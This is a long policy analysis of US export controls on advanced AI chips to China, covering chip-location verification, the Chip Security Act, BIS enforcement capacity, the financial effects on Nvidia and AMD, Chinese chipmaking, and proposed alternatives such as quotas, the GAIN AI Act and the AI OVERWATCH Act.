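Inspections can fail if the inspector doesn't recognize fake equipment. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs.

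A random return request is harder to satisfy with a replica. BIS would name a few chips by serial number, and the owner would have a day or two to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If 50 of a data center's 1,000 chips are missing, a request for 60 random chips has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sixty chips are a lot to remove from working servers, but if half the chips are missing, a request for only five has nearly the same chance of including a missing one.

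The response-time method uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip is at most 500 kilometers away if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Johor, so a genuine reply from a chip in Shenzhen to a server in Johor would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that owners could manipulate the delays and that attackers could take over the trusted servers.

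A chip's location also does not show who is using it. If a Chinese developer rents H100s in Johor, every chip will pass the location test. Audits of cloud providers address this problem, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing makes them more relevant. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers total the calculations each customer performed and report the figure to BIS or an auditor twice a year. For the November rule, providers would also need to report how many chips each customer had at once, because that rule limits computing power rather than total calculations.

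Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner, who supplies the documents and could falsify them. They argue that combining the methods still helps, because a smuggler would have to defeat several at once. That is plausible when the checks draw on different evidence, such as a signed reply from a chip and a visit to the building, but combining checks that all rely on the exporter's paperwork helps much less.

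### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By December 9, the House had included it in its final version of the annual defense policy bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was likely to pass the controls within days. The defense bill also contains the Match Act, another export-control bill, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

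The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, but adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

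Researchers have built a simple version of the response-time method for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. The association's word "infeasible" therefore looks too strong, and "untested" is fairer, because a prototype does not show how the method would work on many chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

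As drafted, the bill would also allow facility inspections or company attestations, as well as signals from the chips. Allowing these weaker methods makes the bill easier to comply with, but an attestation from a dishonest owner is worth little.

Location checks could also reduce American companies' sales. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and a legal requirement for chips to report their location would give foreign buyers another reason to prefer a supplier outside US control. BIS would also have to investigate each chip that stopped reporting, because it might have been smuggled into China or might only be broken or switched off.

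### More rules without more officers

Critics of BIS often argue that more rules without more officers produce less enforcement. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the bureau lacked the resources it needed and relied too much on chipmakers to comply voluntarily, Newsday reported in December 2024.

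Taken literally, the claim does not fit GAO's figures. BIS carried out more checks and took more enforcement actions in 2023 than in 2013. But it also had many more enforcement staff, and checks grew at almost the same rate as positions. This suggests that staffing limits how much BIS can enforce. If the bureau adds rules without adding people, it will probably do about as much enforcement as before, spread over more goods, companies and countries.

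How much work a new rule adds depends on its form. The foundry rule shifts much of the checking to foundries, packaging companies and chip designers, but BIS still has to vet the designers and has already postponed one deadline partly because of its workload. A license requirement for Malaysia means BIS must decide each application. The limit on rented computing takes the most effort per case because someone has to look inside data centers after the chips arrive.

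A shortage of staff also cannot explain every failure. Officers had visited most of the companies in the inspector general's 76 late cases, but specialists in Washington did not process the results on time. In the Megaspeed case, investigators were at least suspicious enough to ask for sales records, and the dispute is over what their superiors did next. New officers would help reduce the delays only if managers tracked their work, and they might not help at all with the problem alleged in the Megaspeed case.

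The November 2026 rule adds the most work in licensing, where BIS is short of staff. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need a license by February 17, 2027. Even if Congress provides the full $450 million, BIS is unlikely to hire and train new licensing officers before then.

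## What the changing rules have done to chipmakers and AI developers

A chipmaker loses the sales that an export restriction forbids. It can lose more money if the restriction changes, because it may already have paid for chips that it could sell only under the old version. Company accounts sometimes have enough detail to separate the two losses. The effects on AI developers are harder to measure, and outsiders mostly have to infer them.

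### Short-lived limits and long lead times

Designing a new processor takes years. Nvidia avoids most of that work by disabling parts of an existing chip for China, but it still has to order silicon, memory and packaging well in advance. Nvidia says that lead times have sometimes exceeded twelve months and that it places orders it cannot cancel. Its chips for China have not had much more than twelve months before the rules changed.

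| Chip | Introduced | Restricted | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 months |
| H20 | Early 2024 | April 2025 | A little over a year |

Parts with a twelve-month lead time, ordered on the day Nvidia introduced the H800, would have arrived after BIS restricted the chip. Nvidia (2026) warns investors that new controls may cover a product by the time it is ready to sell. Companies list even unlikely risks in such warnings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one had already happened with the H20.

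Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the profit margin. Suppose a company spends C on a batch of chips that it can sell only in China, for a total of R. If a new rule makes the whole batch unsellable with probability p, the company breaks even when

(1 − p) × R = C, or p = 1 − C/R.

The right-hand side is the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. Nvidia's was 75 percent in mid-2026 and AMD's was 54 percent. A server maker with a 10 percent margin could accept at most a one-in-ten chance of losing the batch. This calculation leaves out design costs, and chips made for China may earn less than average. Still, it helps explain why Nvidia kept designing chips for China after BIS had restricted its earlier ones, and it suggests that frequent rule changes discourage low-margin companies first.

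### Write-downs at Nvidia and AMD

The clearest evidence comes from the quarter when the government sent Nvidia its letter about the H20. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the letter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s in stock and parts it had agreed to buy. If the restriction had been in place from the start, Nvidia would still have lost the $2.5 billion in sales but would not have built up the stock, so most of the $4.5 billion charge resulted from the change in the rules.

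Adding the two figures would overstate the loss, because both probably include some of the same chips. The first figure is also based on the chips' selling price, while the second is based on what Nvidia paid or owed for them.

AMD had developed the MI308 for China to comply with earlier rules. AMD (2026) lists a charge of $800 million for that chip in the second quarter of 2025, about 10 percent of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia's H20 charge was roughly the same share of its quarterly revenue. Without the charge, AMD would have made an operating profit of $666 million that quarter instead of a loss of $134 million. AMD's accounts record the $800 million as inventory and related charges, although SiliconANGLE (2025) reported it as lost sales.

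A company can reverse an inventory charge if it later sells the goods. In the last quarter of 2025, AMD reversed about $360 million of its charge and reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China. Its net charge for the year was $440 million, a little over half the original.

Nvidia had no such recovery. In August 2025 it thought it might sell up to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter, according to Fortune (2025), but it sold about $50 million worth. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* puts its total revenue from licensed H20s that fiscal year at about $60 million. By then the United States was granting licenses but Beijing was discouraging purchases, so US export rules were not the only cause of the final loss on the H20.

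Beijing's restrictions were the main obstacle to H200 sales. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended on July 26, 2026, because China limited imports that the United States had licensed. Its licensed sales to China then rose from less than 1 percent of data-center revenue in one quarter to about 2 percent, or $2.4 billion, in the next, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan. Nvidia says it could not pass any of the 25 percent US tariff on to its Chinese customers, so the tariff has come out of its own earnings.

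Nvidia may also face a penalty in China for obeying the American rules. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them degraded products. They said this broke the conditions China had set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

### Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers

Before the chip controls, about 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from China. The table, based on Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) and the company's later quarterly filing, covers everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards.

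| Fiscal period | Main rule for data-center chips | Revenue from customers headquartered in China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | October 2022 limits, then October 2023 limits | $12.3 billion | 20 percent |
| Year to January 2025 | October 2023 limits | $25.0 billion | 19 percent |
| Year to January 2026 | License required for the H20 from April 2025 | $19.7 billion | 9 percent |
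| Half-year to July 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | $12.4 billion | 7 percent |

After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia warned that its sales in China would decline significantly and said it was working on chips that would not trigger the restrictions, Fortune (2023) reported. Yet its revenue from Chinese customers doubled in the next fiscal year because demand for AI chips was growing so fast. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell sharply a year later, after the government restricted the H20.

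Nvidia counts these sales by where its direct customers have their headquarters, which may not be where the chips end up. It used to count them by billing address. For the quarter to July 2025, sales to China were $2.8 billion by the old method and $4.0 billion by the new one. Billing addresses can be even more misleading for Singapore, where Nvidia billed $10.1 billion that quarter for products it said were almost always shipped elsewhere.

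The headquarters figures are also a poor measure of AI chip sales. In the quarter to July 2026, Chinese customers spent $7.9 billion, but Nvidia shipped less than $0.9 billion worth of Hopper-generation data-center products, which include the H200, to China. The rest was for other products, such as gaming and workstation cards, or for goods delivered outside China.

If Chinese customers had kept their 19 percent share in the year to January 2026, they would have spent about $47 billion with Nvidia, $27 billion more than they did. This estimate of Nvidia's loss assumes it could have made the extra chips. Nvidia has reported supply constraints, and while chips are scarce, a sale to China may only replace a sale to someone else. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion. If supply catches up with demand, the loss of Chinese customers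 will cost Nvidia more.

### Lost sales and research spending

Chip companies argue that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps the United States ahead. In 2020, before the AI boom, Boston Consulting Group projected that the restrictions then in force would cost American chipmakers 16 percent of their revenue over several years, and that a complete ban on sales to China would cost them 37 percent. It expected deep cuts in research to follow.

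Nvidia has not made such cuts. Its research and development spending rose by 58 percent in the quarter to April 2026, to $6.3 billion, and by 64 percent in the next quarter, to $7.1 billion. This spending fell as a share of revenue, from 9.9 percent in the year to January 2025 to 7.5 percent in the first half of fiscal 2027, because revenue grew faster.

Nvidia might have spent even more on research with full access to China, but there is no way to know. Nvidia is also a poor test of the argument that lost sales reduce research, because few companies have gained as much from AI. A maker of chipmaking equipment that lost a fifth of its sales, with no boom elsewhere to replace them, could well have to cut research.

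A study of earlier export controls comes closer to measuring their effect. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to the controls. The suppliers' shares did worse than market movements would predict, for a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Bank lending to the suppliers fell, as did their profitability and employment. The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced the lost business with customers at home or in friendly countries.

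The $130 billion measures what investors expected, not lost sales. The study also covers controls on particular customers rather than performance limits on chips. In the study, suppliers became more likely to drop other Chinese customers too, including ones the controls did not cover. They may have been afraid of breaking the current rules, or they may have expected the next rule to cover those customers as well. In the second case, they lost sales that were still legal because they expected the rules to change.

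### What Chinese developers train on

Chips that a developer bought legally keep working after BIS tightens the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days. Nvidia could freely sell the H800 to China for only about seven months, and DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months after BIS restricted the chip.

The H20 left a larger stock. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in early 2025, or about 380,000 chips at an assumed price of $12,000 each. Together they equal about 57,000 H100s in total processing performance (TPP), and considerably more for running finished models. A restriction that arrives after several generations of permitted chips therefore takes years to have its full effect, as the old chips wear out or become outdated.

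Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek wrote that its later model V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. DeepSeek had less reason to invent a weakness in its own model than Liang had to exaggerate an obstacle that made the company's results more impressive.

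The tripling of H200 server prices in China also suggests this. But the increase cannot be attributed to American rules alone, because by 2026 Beijing was also limiting imports and AI chips were scarce in most countries.

In early 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, counted the large AI computing clusters it could find worldwide and located about 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The figures are now old, and Epoch AI thought it had found only 10 to 20 percent of the total. It also counted clusters by location, so a data center in Johor that Alibaba uses would count as Malaysian. Chinese developers can therefore probably use more computing power than the clusters in China provide. How much more depends on how much they rent, and customs offices don't record rentals.

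The rule changes also make extra work for Chinese developers, because software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted to run on Huawei's. Within months, a company that planned a data center around the H20 in early 2025 saw Washington restrict the chip and then allow it again, and saw Beijing discourage purchases. Such a company may now prefer a weaker chip with a reliable supply to a stronger one that either government can block. This is an inference from buyers' incentives, and it is hard to test because Beijing has also pressed the same companies to buy Chinese chips.

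### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026, roughly twice its output for 2025.

The 910C reportedly performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or four-fifths that of an H100 or H200. It has less memory bandwidth than the H200.

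| Chips | TPP per chip | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's reported plan for 2026 | About 12,500 | About 7.5 billion |
| 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong | 15,832 | About 9.5 billion |

If both reports are right, the H200s held up in Hong Kong by Beijing's import policy have more total computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in a year.

Huawei's output is also a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make. Each 910C contains two dies, so the nearly three million dies that TSMC is thought to have made for Huawei's supply chain would be enough for almost 1.5 million processors. Huawei could increase its output for some time by drawing on those dies and its stored foreign memory. Its output after both run out would be a better measure.

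Nvidia says its exclusion from China's data-center market has helped its competitors build larger groups of developers and customers, which they will use to challenge it worldwide. The effect is plausible, but Nvidia gives no figures for it and would gain from looser rules.

China had been trying to build its own chip industry long before the US chip controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. By the summer of 2022, SMIC was making chips on a 7-nanometer process. Some of the industry's growth since the controls would have happened without them, although earlier American restrictions on Huawei and SMIC had given the Chinese government reason to hurry.

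Permission to sell the H200 did not help separate the two causes, because Beijing limited imports of the chip and buyers never had a free choice between it and Huawei's chips. If they had, a fall in Huawei's sales would have suggested that American controls were the main reason Chinese companies had bought from it. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and that Beijing then kept many of those customers from going back.

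### Cloud companies and developers in other countries

The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice, but companies had to prepare for it. Its comment period was due to close on May 15, 2025, the day most of its requirements were due to start. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) sent its comments a month early to give officials time to change the rule. BIS abandoned enforcement two days before the deadline, but careful companies had already paid lawyers and compliance staff to get ready. Companies don't normally report such spending separately, so the total is unknown.

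The association predicted that the limits for each country would hurt small cloud companies most. One large company could use up a country's allocation, and applicants would have reason to apply early and request more chips than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. Replacements for broken chips could also count against the allocation. If a data center with 10,000 H100s replaced 5 percent of them in a year, the 500 new chips would take up 1 percent of the country's three-year allocation.

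The exception for small orders would also have covered fewer chips as they became more powerful. The association said that some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years. The yearly limit of about 1,700 H100s would have covered only about 480 B300s. The arithmetic is sound, but these objections come from sellers and describe predicted harm from a rule that BIS never applied.

Compliance also costs a small company more in proportion to its size. Suppose a cloud company needs two specialists, at a total cost of $400,000 a year, to check who owns its customers and keep up with the rules. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million and 0.004 percent for one with sales of $10 billion. The smaller company may decide to turn away any customer whose ownership takes time to investigate, including some start-ups with no connection to China.

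Nvidia's accounts do not show whether developers outside the United States and China have lost access to chips. Its direct sales to customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China fell slightly in the year to January 2026, to $4.3 billion, while its total revenue rose by 65 percent. But many foreign developers use Nvidia chips through American cloud companies or buy them in servers from Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

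According to Nvidia, the controls have also led some customers outside China to design their products without American chips. These customers have few alternatives at the top of the market. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's performance lead, but not by enough to threaten its dominance. Both are also American companies, subject to the same export rules.

For a developer in one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, the most immediate effect is the wait for a license. The best chip gets about 13 percent faster in 90 days on the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, so the hardware loses little of its value in that time. But during the wait, the developer still has to pay for a building, a power connection and engineers who have nothing to run.

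## What the cycle of rules does and does not prove

Opponents and supporters of the chip controls cite the same long list of revisions. Its length proves little, because BIS would have revised the rules often whether they were working well or badly. People involved in the debate explain the revisions in four ways: the controls are futile, BIS is learning, it writes its rules too narrowly and too late, or companies and governments bargain over them.

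### Futile controls

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and pointed to the growth of Chinese competitors. Other critics stress how often companies get around the rules. Together they argue:

1. Companies have found a way around every major rule.
2. Every new rule leaves another way open.
3. The controls push Chinese companies to buy and improve Chinese chips.
4. So the controls cost American companies sales without holding China back.

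When Cinelli used the word "futility" in her testimony, she was criticizing officials who don't explain their decisions and then correct exporters afterwards. She wanted to keep export laws and improve them.

Buyers lose much more computing power with some workarounds than with others. The A800 kept all of the A100's computing power, while the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's. Critics can reply that the H20 still runs trained models well, so Nvidia gave up less than that figure suggests.

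Chinese companies have always had another way around the rules, but the remaining ways may be getting worse. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies got as much as a quarter of their computing power by remotely using Nvidia chips abroad. They can still split rentals among unconnected data centers or buy gaming cards, but neither works well for training a large model.

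The claim that the controls pushed China to make its own chips is partly right. The controls sent customers to Huawei, but they did not start China's drive to build its own chip industry.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because companies do not pay to get around a rule that has no effect on them. A more careful critic would say that the controls slow China now but strengthen its chip industry later. The number of revisions does not show which effect is larger.

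### Learning against an opponent

BIS has described its own revisions as learning. It said in 2023 that it had expected unintended effects and wanted room to correct them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put the idea in general terms. They distinguish "tame" technical problems, such as adding location checks to a chip's firmware, from "wicked" ones, which need constant adaptation because each attempted solution can cause new difficulties. They count the enforcement of export controls as wicked. Applied to the chip rules, the argument is:

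1. Sellers and buyers adapt to every rule.
2. Officials cannot foresee every adaptation, and each fix can cause new problems.
3. A government that watches and revises does better than one that waits for a perfect rule.
4. So frequent revision is a sign of competent control.

Not every revision was a response to an opponent. One corrected BIS's own error of writing kilopascals instead of pascals. Agencies also learn from their own mistakes, but they can't blame those mistakes on a clever opponent.

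Officials foresaw some of the adaptations. BIS asked the public about cloud access in October 2023 and restricted it three years later. Defenders of BIS can say that it knew about the gap but not how to close it, because it had treated rented computing as a service since 2009. That explains some of the delay, but BIS eventually restricted access using powers it already had.

Watching how the rules work and revising them also depends on officials being able to see the results. BIS has not published estimates of how many chips smugglers divert, and its managers did not know how many checks were overdue. Good information can help, as when BIS issued its foundry rule within months of the discovery of a TSMC die in a Huawei processor.

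The conclusion is too generous because it would hold no matter how many times the rules were revised. It would be more convincing if later rules needed fewer corrections than earlier ones, but BIS had to correct the foundry rule within a month. Hendrycks and colleagues would not defend every revision either, since they write that the challenges of AI are too serious for "piecemeal measures".

### Too narrow and too late

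Cinelli told the congressional commission that US export laws have been reactive and need to become "anticipatory". Representative Moolenaar, who welcomed the November 2026 rule, complained that China had exploited the loopholes for years. Their complaints fit together as follows:

1. BIS acts only after a problem has become serious.
2. It then writes a rule for the product or route it has just noticed.
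3. It writes in a hurry, so it has to correct the text.
4. Broader rules, written earlier, would have needed fewer revisions.

BIS was not always late, since it issued the first chip rule almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the industry were thinking about AI chips. The criticism that it acts too late is fairer for the rules that followed, especially the one on rented computing.

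BIS has also tried a broad rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world. A new administration abandoned it because it offended dozens of countries. Supporters of broader rules can answer that BIS could have restricted more products and uses for China without sorting US allies into tiers.

BIS can consistently be accused of both lateness and haste, because an agency that waits for a crisis usually has to hurry once it comes. With more time, BIS would have avoided some drafting errors, but it still would not have foreseen every chip Nvidia could design.

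Broad rules also lead to revisions. For example, BIS had to add ways to let phone and camera chips through because the presumption in the foundry rule was so broad. Broader rules would probably have led to fewer new restrictions and more exemptions.

### Lobbying and bargaining

Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". They wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. On the left, Senator Elizabeth Warren has warned that corporate profits may override national security, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Critics like these argue:

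1. Chip companies and foreign governments press Washington to relax the rules.
2. The main relaxations followed that pressure, without new technical evidence.
3. Officials leave gaps open when closing them would cost sales or endanger a trade deal.
4. So influence and diplomacy explain the sequence better than technical need does.

Companies lobby on both sides. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reports that Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers first, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Microsoft buys many of these chips, so it stood to gain. The critics can reply that the White House sided with Nvidia.

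A relaxation that follows lobbying may have other causes, but officials have sometimes said themselves that a relaxation was part of a bargain. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to talks about Chinese magnets. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration feared the bill would conflict with its recent chip deals with China.

It is harder to show that officials knowingly protected a gap in the rules. BIS had reason to doubt that it could regulate remote access to chips, although it eventually acted without the bill that would have clarified its powers.

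Lobbying does little to explain the many technical corrections. For example, no company needed to persuade BIS to restore the controls it had dropped by mistake in October 2023.

### Episodes that fit badly

If the controls were futile, each new restriction would leave Chinese developers with about as much computing power as before, at little extra cost. If BIS were mainly learning, it would change the rules when it got new information. If the main problem were that rules are drafted too narrowly, broad rules would last longer. If lobbying explained most changes, BIS would rarely impose restrictions that cost powerful companies a lot of money.

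| Episode | Best explanation | Explanation that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| BIS restricts the A800 and H800 in October 2023 | The first rule was too narrow | Lobbying |
| BIS corrects its text in April 2024 | Haste | Futility |
| The government restricts the H20 in April 2025 and promises licenses in July | Bargaining | Learning |
| BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 | Diplomacy and a new administration | Narrow drafting |
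| BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 | Bargaining | Learning |
| BIS restricts rented computing in November 2026 | The earlier rules were too narrow | Lobbying |

Counting the H20 reversal as learning requires identifying something officials discovered between April and July 2025. Nobody announced that the chip had become less useful to a Chinese supercomputer. Officials may have learned how much American industry needs Chinese magnets, but if that counts, so does any change of mind.

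The November 2026 rule is the hardest to explain by lobbying and diplomacy. It cut Chinese companies off from up to a quarter of their computing power, and BIS released it as President Trump was leaving to meet Xi Jinping. People who favor the lobbying explanation can reply that Nvidia may lose little while chips are scarce, because, as the Wall Street Journal noted, American companies might take over the chips that Chinese customers can no longer rent. They can also point out that Nvidia had lost influence because of Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive.

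Events in Congress support the second reply. The Business Times reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, got lawmakers to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill in 2025. A year later, according to the same report, criticism of Huang led lawmakers to back three export-control bills. Nvidia's loss of influence helps explain why Congress acted in December 2026. It does not explain why BIS chose a limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) or counted linked data centers together, because those choices depended on technical judgments.

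No single explanation covers all six episodes. Drafting and technical problems explain most of the restrictions and corrections, while bargaining explains the largest relaxations of 2025, so a remedy for one cause may do nothing about the other.

### A limit that rises with the market

Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen wants to buy 10,000 H200s in early 2027. BIS would currently decide that application case by case.

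BIS might instead use a sliding scale that allows any chip with up to a quarter of the best American chip's TPP. If the best chip is Nvidia's B300, at about 56,000, the limit is 14,000 and BIS refuses sales of the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832. Once an American company sells a chip with a TPP about 13 percent higher than the B300's, the limit rises above the H200's TPP and BIS allows the sales.

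This would avoid the periodic increases that the United States needed for computers in the 1990s, but BIS would have to clarify the benchmark. For example, it would have to decide whether to count a chip that a cloud company makes only for its own data centers. Manufacturers could also double the benchmark by putting more dies in one package, without improving the silicon. And because Nvidia's products would often set the benchmark, Nvidia could increase what it may sell to China by releasing a bigger chip.

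### A ban on AI chips for one country

If the United States banned all AI chip exports to China, BIS would refuse the 10,000 H200s without studying the buyer. It would need no review policy, volume cap or license conditions, so companies would have none to negotiate over.

A ban would still require a definition, because phones, cars and gaming computers also contain chips that run AI models. BIS would have to either ban those too or write exemptions. If it wrote exemptions, manufacturers would design products to qualify for them.

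BIS would also need to extend the rules to more countries and services. The Shenzhen company would look for resellers in Southeast Asia or rent from several data centers abroad, and higher prices in China would encourage smuggling. The United States would also lose a concession it has offered in trade talks, unless it treated the ban itself as negotiable, and then the reversals would continue.

### A limit on total quantity

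A quota would count all the computing power China buys, however powerful each chip is. The 10,000 H200s total about 158 million TPP. If China had the quota of 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule gave an ordinary middle-tier country, this sale would use a fifth of it.

Under a quota that covered all data-center chips, Nvidia would gain nothing by designing a chip just below a performance limit, and a buyer could not get around the quota by linking many weak chips. BIS would therefore have less reason to extend the controls to weaker chips. But buyers would favor chips that offer more memory bandwidth per unit of TPP. With a quota of 158 million TPP, China could buy about 67,000 H20s, which would have more than five times the total memory bandwidth of the H200s allowed under the same quota. That would suit a company that mainly runs trained models, and BIS might soon need a second quota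 for memory.

BIS would also have to write rules for dividing the quota among buyers, replacing broken chips and returning unused shares. The Semiconductor Industry Association had predicted such problems under the AI Diffusion Rule. Smuggled chips would not count against the quota.

### A broad standard

Congress or BIS could drop the numerical limits and forbid sales that would "significantly" advance China's military or its most capable AI. Officials would decide what "significantly" means. Chip designers would have no published number to aim for, and BIS would not need to revise a formula each time chips changed.

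Reasonable officials could disagree about the Shenzhen order, so one might approve it in March and another might refuse an identical order in June. The 10,000 chips have enough computing power to repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3 model in less than 12 days, which sounds significant, but they are a small addition to the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

Kaplow's analysis suggests that under such a standard, companies would pay more for legal advice and ask BIS for guidance until its answers amounted to a rule. Cinelli complained that officials already justify decisions with vague references to national security or foreign policy, which do not help exporters avoid the next mistake. She also warned that BIS might need clearer instructions from Congress if the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, as it did a month later.

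Giving officials broad discretion would prevent many technical corrections but make reversals easier. That makes it a poor remedy for people who blame lobbying for the cycle of rules, though it suits those who trust officials to learn.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress could instead limit the executive's discretion. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the defense bill (Congressional Record, 2025). Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* explains that the act's main requirement applies before a company can get a license to export chips to China or another country of concern. The company would have to certify that it had publicly offered the chips to American buyers and given them a right of first refusal.

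Under the bill, Nvidia would have had to offer the 10,000 H200s in the United States before selling them to Shenzhen. When chips are scarce, an American cloud company might buy them all. The bill could have prevented later rules to protect American supply, but BIS would have had to decide how long an offer must stay open and at what price, and whether an American company could buy chips just to keep them from a competitor.

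CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* objects that the bill would have applied even to older chips designed to comply with earlier restrictions. If no American company wants those chips, a public offer only delays the sale. Supporters could answer that the delay would be short if demand is that low.

The Senate passed the bill as part of its defense bill in October 2025, but lawmakers left it out of the final version that December, and it has not become law. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the omission a major win for Nvidia. However, the executive branch's January 2026 rule on the H200, which protects American orders, adopted the bill's core principles, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

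### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to congressional oversight of arms sales. Mast later offered a revised version, dated June 27, as an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

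In that version, BIS would have to refuse every license for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a performance density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the ban would start at much lower levels, including a TPP of 4,800 at any density, so Nvidia could not avoid it by designing a new chip with a TPP just under 21,000. The ban would not cover the H200, which was already on the market by that date and is below the higher limits, with a density of about 19.4.

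The Shenzhen company would still have trouble getting its 10,000 chips:

1. The bill cancels any license BIS has already issued for the sale.
2. BIS must refuse a new application within one business day until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress a national AI strategy.
3. BIS must then certify that the license has enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer will never support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, even indirectly.
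4. Congress has at least 30 days to review the sale before BIS can issue the license.

The June version sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that opposed sales could prolong the freeze by not writing it. The certification may be a greater obstacle, because officials who believe what BIS has written about military-civil fusion since 2022 could hardly give that certification for a large Chinese cloud company.

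Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* says that Congress could ban H200 sales the executive had allowed. Congress could do this only by passing a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so opponents of the sales would normally need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The original bill, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), gave such resolutions a fast track in both chambers, but the June version dropped the fast track.

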